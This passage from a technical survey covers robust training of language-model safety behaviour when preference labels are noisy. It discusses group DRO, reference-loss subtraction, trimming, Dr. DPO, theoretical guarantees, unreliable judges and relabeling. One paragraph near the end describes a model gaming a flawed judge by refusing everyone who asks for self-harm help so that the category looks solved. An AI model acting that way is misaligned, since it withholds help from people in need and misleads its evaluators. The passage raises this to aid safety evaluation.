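Results were mixed on records from four heart hospitals. The smallest had 123 patients, and the safety margin cut its reference loss from 0.24 to 0.08, which meant that much of its irreducible loss was counted as reducible. Subtraction had a higher worst-group reducible loss than group DRO (0.276 compared with 0.197) but a slightly lower plain worst-group loss (0.558 compared with 0.589). A rare harm category would have the same problem, because a reference model trained on 50 examples gives little evidence of what a better model could achieve.

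*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes a method that avoids the extra training runs and was nearly twice as fast as Agarwal and Zhang's. On CelebA, the method did better than group DRO when some groups had noisier labels than others, but slightly worse without the added noise.

*Model Steering* (2025) subtracts a reference model's loss from the loss on each example instead of each group. An example with a wrong label tends to have a high loss under both models, so the difference is small and the example gets little weight. This works only if the reference model has not learned the same error.

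Subtracting each category's lowest possible loss changes which category gets the weight, but it leaves the wrong labels in the training data. It also cannot correct for systematic errors, because they don't raise that loss.

### Trimming the highest losses

Trimming leaves the highest-loss examples out of the update, on the assumption that many of them have wrong labels. *DORO* (2021) identifies outliers as a direct cause of instability in robust training and suggests its remedy could extend to group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), a paper on predicting the time until an event, trims the data and gives extra weight to the worst of what remains.

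For harm categories, the trimming should happen within each category, because trimming the whole pool could remove most of the worst category. In the self-harm example, at a margin of 3, each flipped pair has a loss of 3.05 and each clean pair has a loss of 0.05. Dropping the fifth of pairs with the highest loss lowers the category's average from 0.65 to 0.05.

But suppose every label in a cybercrime category is correct and the model fails badly on the fifth of the pairs that disguise the request as fiction. The losses could be identical to those in the self-harm example. Trimming would then remove the failures that worst-category training is supposed to fix.

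*Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) measured how badly a focus on difficult examples can fail when labels are wrong. It tested JTT, which trains one model, finds the examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra copies of them. On Waterbirds, flipping 20% of labels reduced JTT's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 6.0%, but reduced that of average-loss training only from 68.7% to 64.9%.

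SSA, which runs group DRO on predicted group labels, fell from 88.7% to 80.3% on Waterbirds and from 89.9% to 67.4% on CelebA with some labels flipped. Some of that decline may come from worse group predictions, because the groups in these datasets depend partly on the noisy labels. The flips were also spread over all groups, so the test does not isolate the effect of one bad category.

Oh and colleagues propose copying examples on which the model is uncertain instead of those it gets wrong. Uncertainty depends on the model's prediction, not the recorded label, so flipping a label doesn't immediately make the method more likely to copy that example. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.8% with clean labels and 83.2% with 20% of labels flipped. The weakness for safety training is that a model can be confidently wrong. If it confidently complies with every disguised malware request, the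 method would not select those requests.

### Robust preference losses

Another option is to make the loss inside each category less sensitive to wrong preferences. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, do this with Dr. DPO. If ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, Dr. DPO minimizes

−β′ log [ average of exp(−ℓ/β′) ],

where β′ is a constant, normally 1. The effect is to multiply each pair's gradient by a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′), so pairs with a high loss have less influence. Although the method takes its name from distributionally robust optimization, it shifts weight toward low-loss pairs, while group DRO shifts weight toward high-loss categories.

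At a margin of 3, ordinary DPO gives a flipped pair 20 times the influence of a clean one, while Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 gives them equal influence. If 80% of the labels are correct, the clean pairs therefore always outweigh the flipped ones under Dr. DPO, and the margin can keep growing past 1.4.

With 20% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO lowers the minimum possible loss from 0.50 to −log 0.8, or about 0.22. This minimum is still above zero, so group DRO combined with Dr. DPO could still put too much weight on the noisy category. Setting β′ to 0.5 would halve the minimum to 0.11, but it would also further reduce the influence of correct pairs that are hard for the model to fit.

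Wu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic HH, a set of about 170,000 conversations, using the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Training labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63 | 66.22 |
| 20% | 61.28 | 64.19 |
| 40% | 55.23 | 58.83 |

Dr. DPO's gain without added label flips suggests that the original data already contains errors. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 rated the Dr. DPO model's answers above the dataset's preferred answers 61.65% of the time, compared with 49.00% for the DPO model's answers. The experiments flipped labels across the whole dataset and did not measure refusal or harm categories.

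A developer combining Dr. DPO with group DRO should compute the average separately for each category. A pooled average gives a neglected category less influence because its losses are high, which works against the worst-category objective.

### Theory for corrupted and uncertain groups

In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for group DRO when an adversary may corrupt labels in any way. Their model is a single artificial neuron trained on squared loss. The proof assumes that the groups are known, extreme inputs are rare, and the inputs in every group vary enough in all directions.

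Under these conditions, their algorithm finds parameters whose squared distance from the best ones is at most

C × OPT + ε,

where OPT is the best neuron's loss on its worst group, C is a constant above 1 and ε is a small error that shrinks with more data. One badly corrupted group can raise OPT and loosen the guarantee for the whole model. If C were 5 and corruption raised OPT from 0.02 to 0.20, the main part of the bound would rise from 0.1 to 1.0. The result is a real advance over theory that requires a convex loss, but a single neuron is still a very long way from a language model.

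*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) treats corrupted training data and later changes in the test data as separate problems. Safety developers should do the same. They need to guard against high loss in particular groups when the mix of harmful requests changes, but should trust some of the high-loss data less when labels are wrong.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty from small samples and from changes within a group. Its method replaces each group's loss with the worst loss over all distributions within a certain distance of the group's training data. In practice, the method shifts each example in the direction that raises its loss, with a penalty for moving too far, and then updates the group weights as usual. The paper proves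 convergence under smoothness assumptions.

In a test on census data, models trained with the method predicted income for six groups defined by race and income. The mix of education levels differed between training and test data. Worst-group accuracy averaged 61.3% over ten runs, compared with 56.1% for group DRO and 8.2% for average-loss training. Protection against such differences could help with reworded cybercrime requests, but it doesn't fix wrong labels. Shifting a mislabeled example to raise its loss could even give the noisy category more weight.

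### Disputed refusals and unreliable judges

Some labels are neither right nor wrong because people disagree about the rule. If half the annotators want the model to answer requests for tailored legal advice and half want it to refuse, the lowest possible DPO loss is 0.69, the same as before training. Because the category's loss can't improve, group DRO will eventually give it nearly all the weight. A robust loss can't resolve the disagreement, so the developer has to choose a policy and relabel the pairs to match it, or leave the category out of the maximum until there is a policy.

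In reinforcement learning, an unreliable judge can also make the wrong category look worst. Suppose the model's true failure rate is 2% on self-harm and 12% on cybercrime. On self-harm, the judge flags 15% of safe answers and misses 5% of unsafe ones. On cybercrime, it flags 1% of safe answers and misses 40% of unsafe ones. The measured failure rates are then 16.6% for self-harm and 8.1% for cybercrime, so the objective puts the weight on self-harm.

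If the developer knows the judge's error rates in each category, the true failure rate is

(measured rate − a) / (1 − a − b),

where a is the share of safe answers that the judge flags and b is the share of unsafe answers that it misses. This recovers the 2% and 12%. But the error rates need hand-checked answers from every category, and small samples make the correction unreliable. With 100 safe self-harm answers, the estimate of a could easily be off by seven percentage points, which would shift the corrected rate by about nine.

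Judge errors can also change what the model learns. If the judge flags supportive answers about self-harm as unsafe but accepts refusals, the model can lower its measured failure rate by refusing everyone who asks for help. The category then looks solved, so evaluators need to test separately how the model responds to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### Relabeling the highest-weight category

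When a category keeps a high weight but its failure rate stays flat, a developer can often relabel a sample of its data to find out whether the category is neglected or mislabeled.

Two reviewers should independently label about 100 randomly chosen pairs without seeing the original labels. Pairs from a low-weight category should be mixed in to show how often the reviewers disagree with the original labels on ordinary data. If the reviewers disagree with each other, the problem may be the policy rather than the annotators.

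Suppose the category's loss is 0.52 and the reviewers find 20 wrong labels in 100. The true error rate is probably between 13% and 29%, which puts the lowest possible loss between about 0.39 and 0.60 if the errors are random. The category's loss may already be as low as it can go, so the developer should correct the labels before giving it more training. If the reviewers find only three errors, the estimated lowest possible loss is about 0.13, so the category has plenty of room to improve and its high weight is probably justified.

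The random sample measures the error rate, but checking the highest-loss pairs usually finds errors faster. Systematic errors require a different sample because they can leave a category with low loss and almost no weight. Checking a few dozen pairs from each low-weight category, chosen to include disguised and unusual requests, would catch some of them.

After correcting the labels, the developer should reset the category weights. Otherwise, the weight that built up from the wrong labels can dominate training for hundreds more updates.
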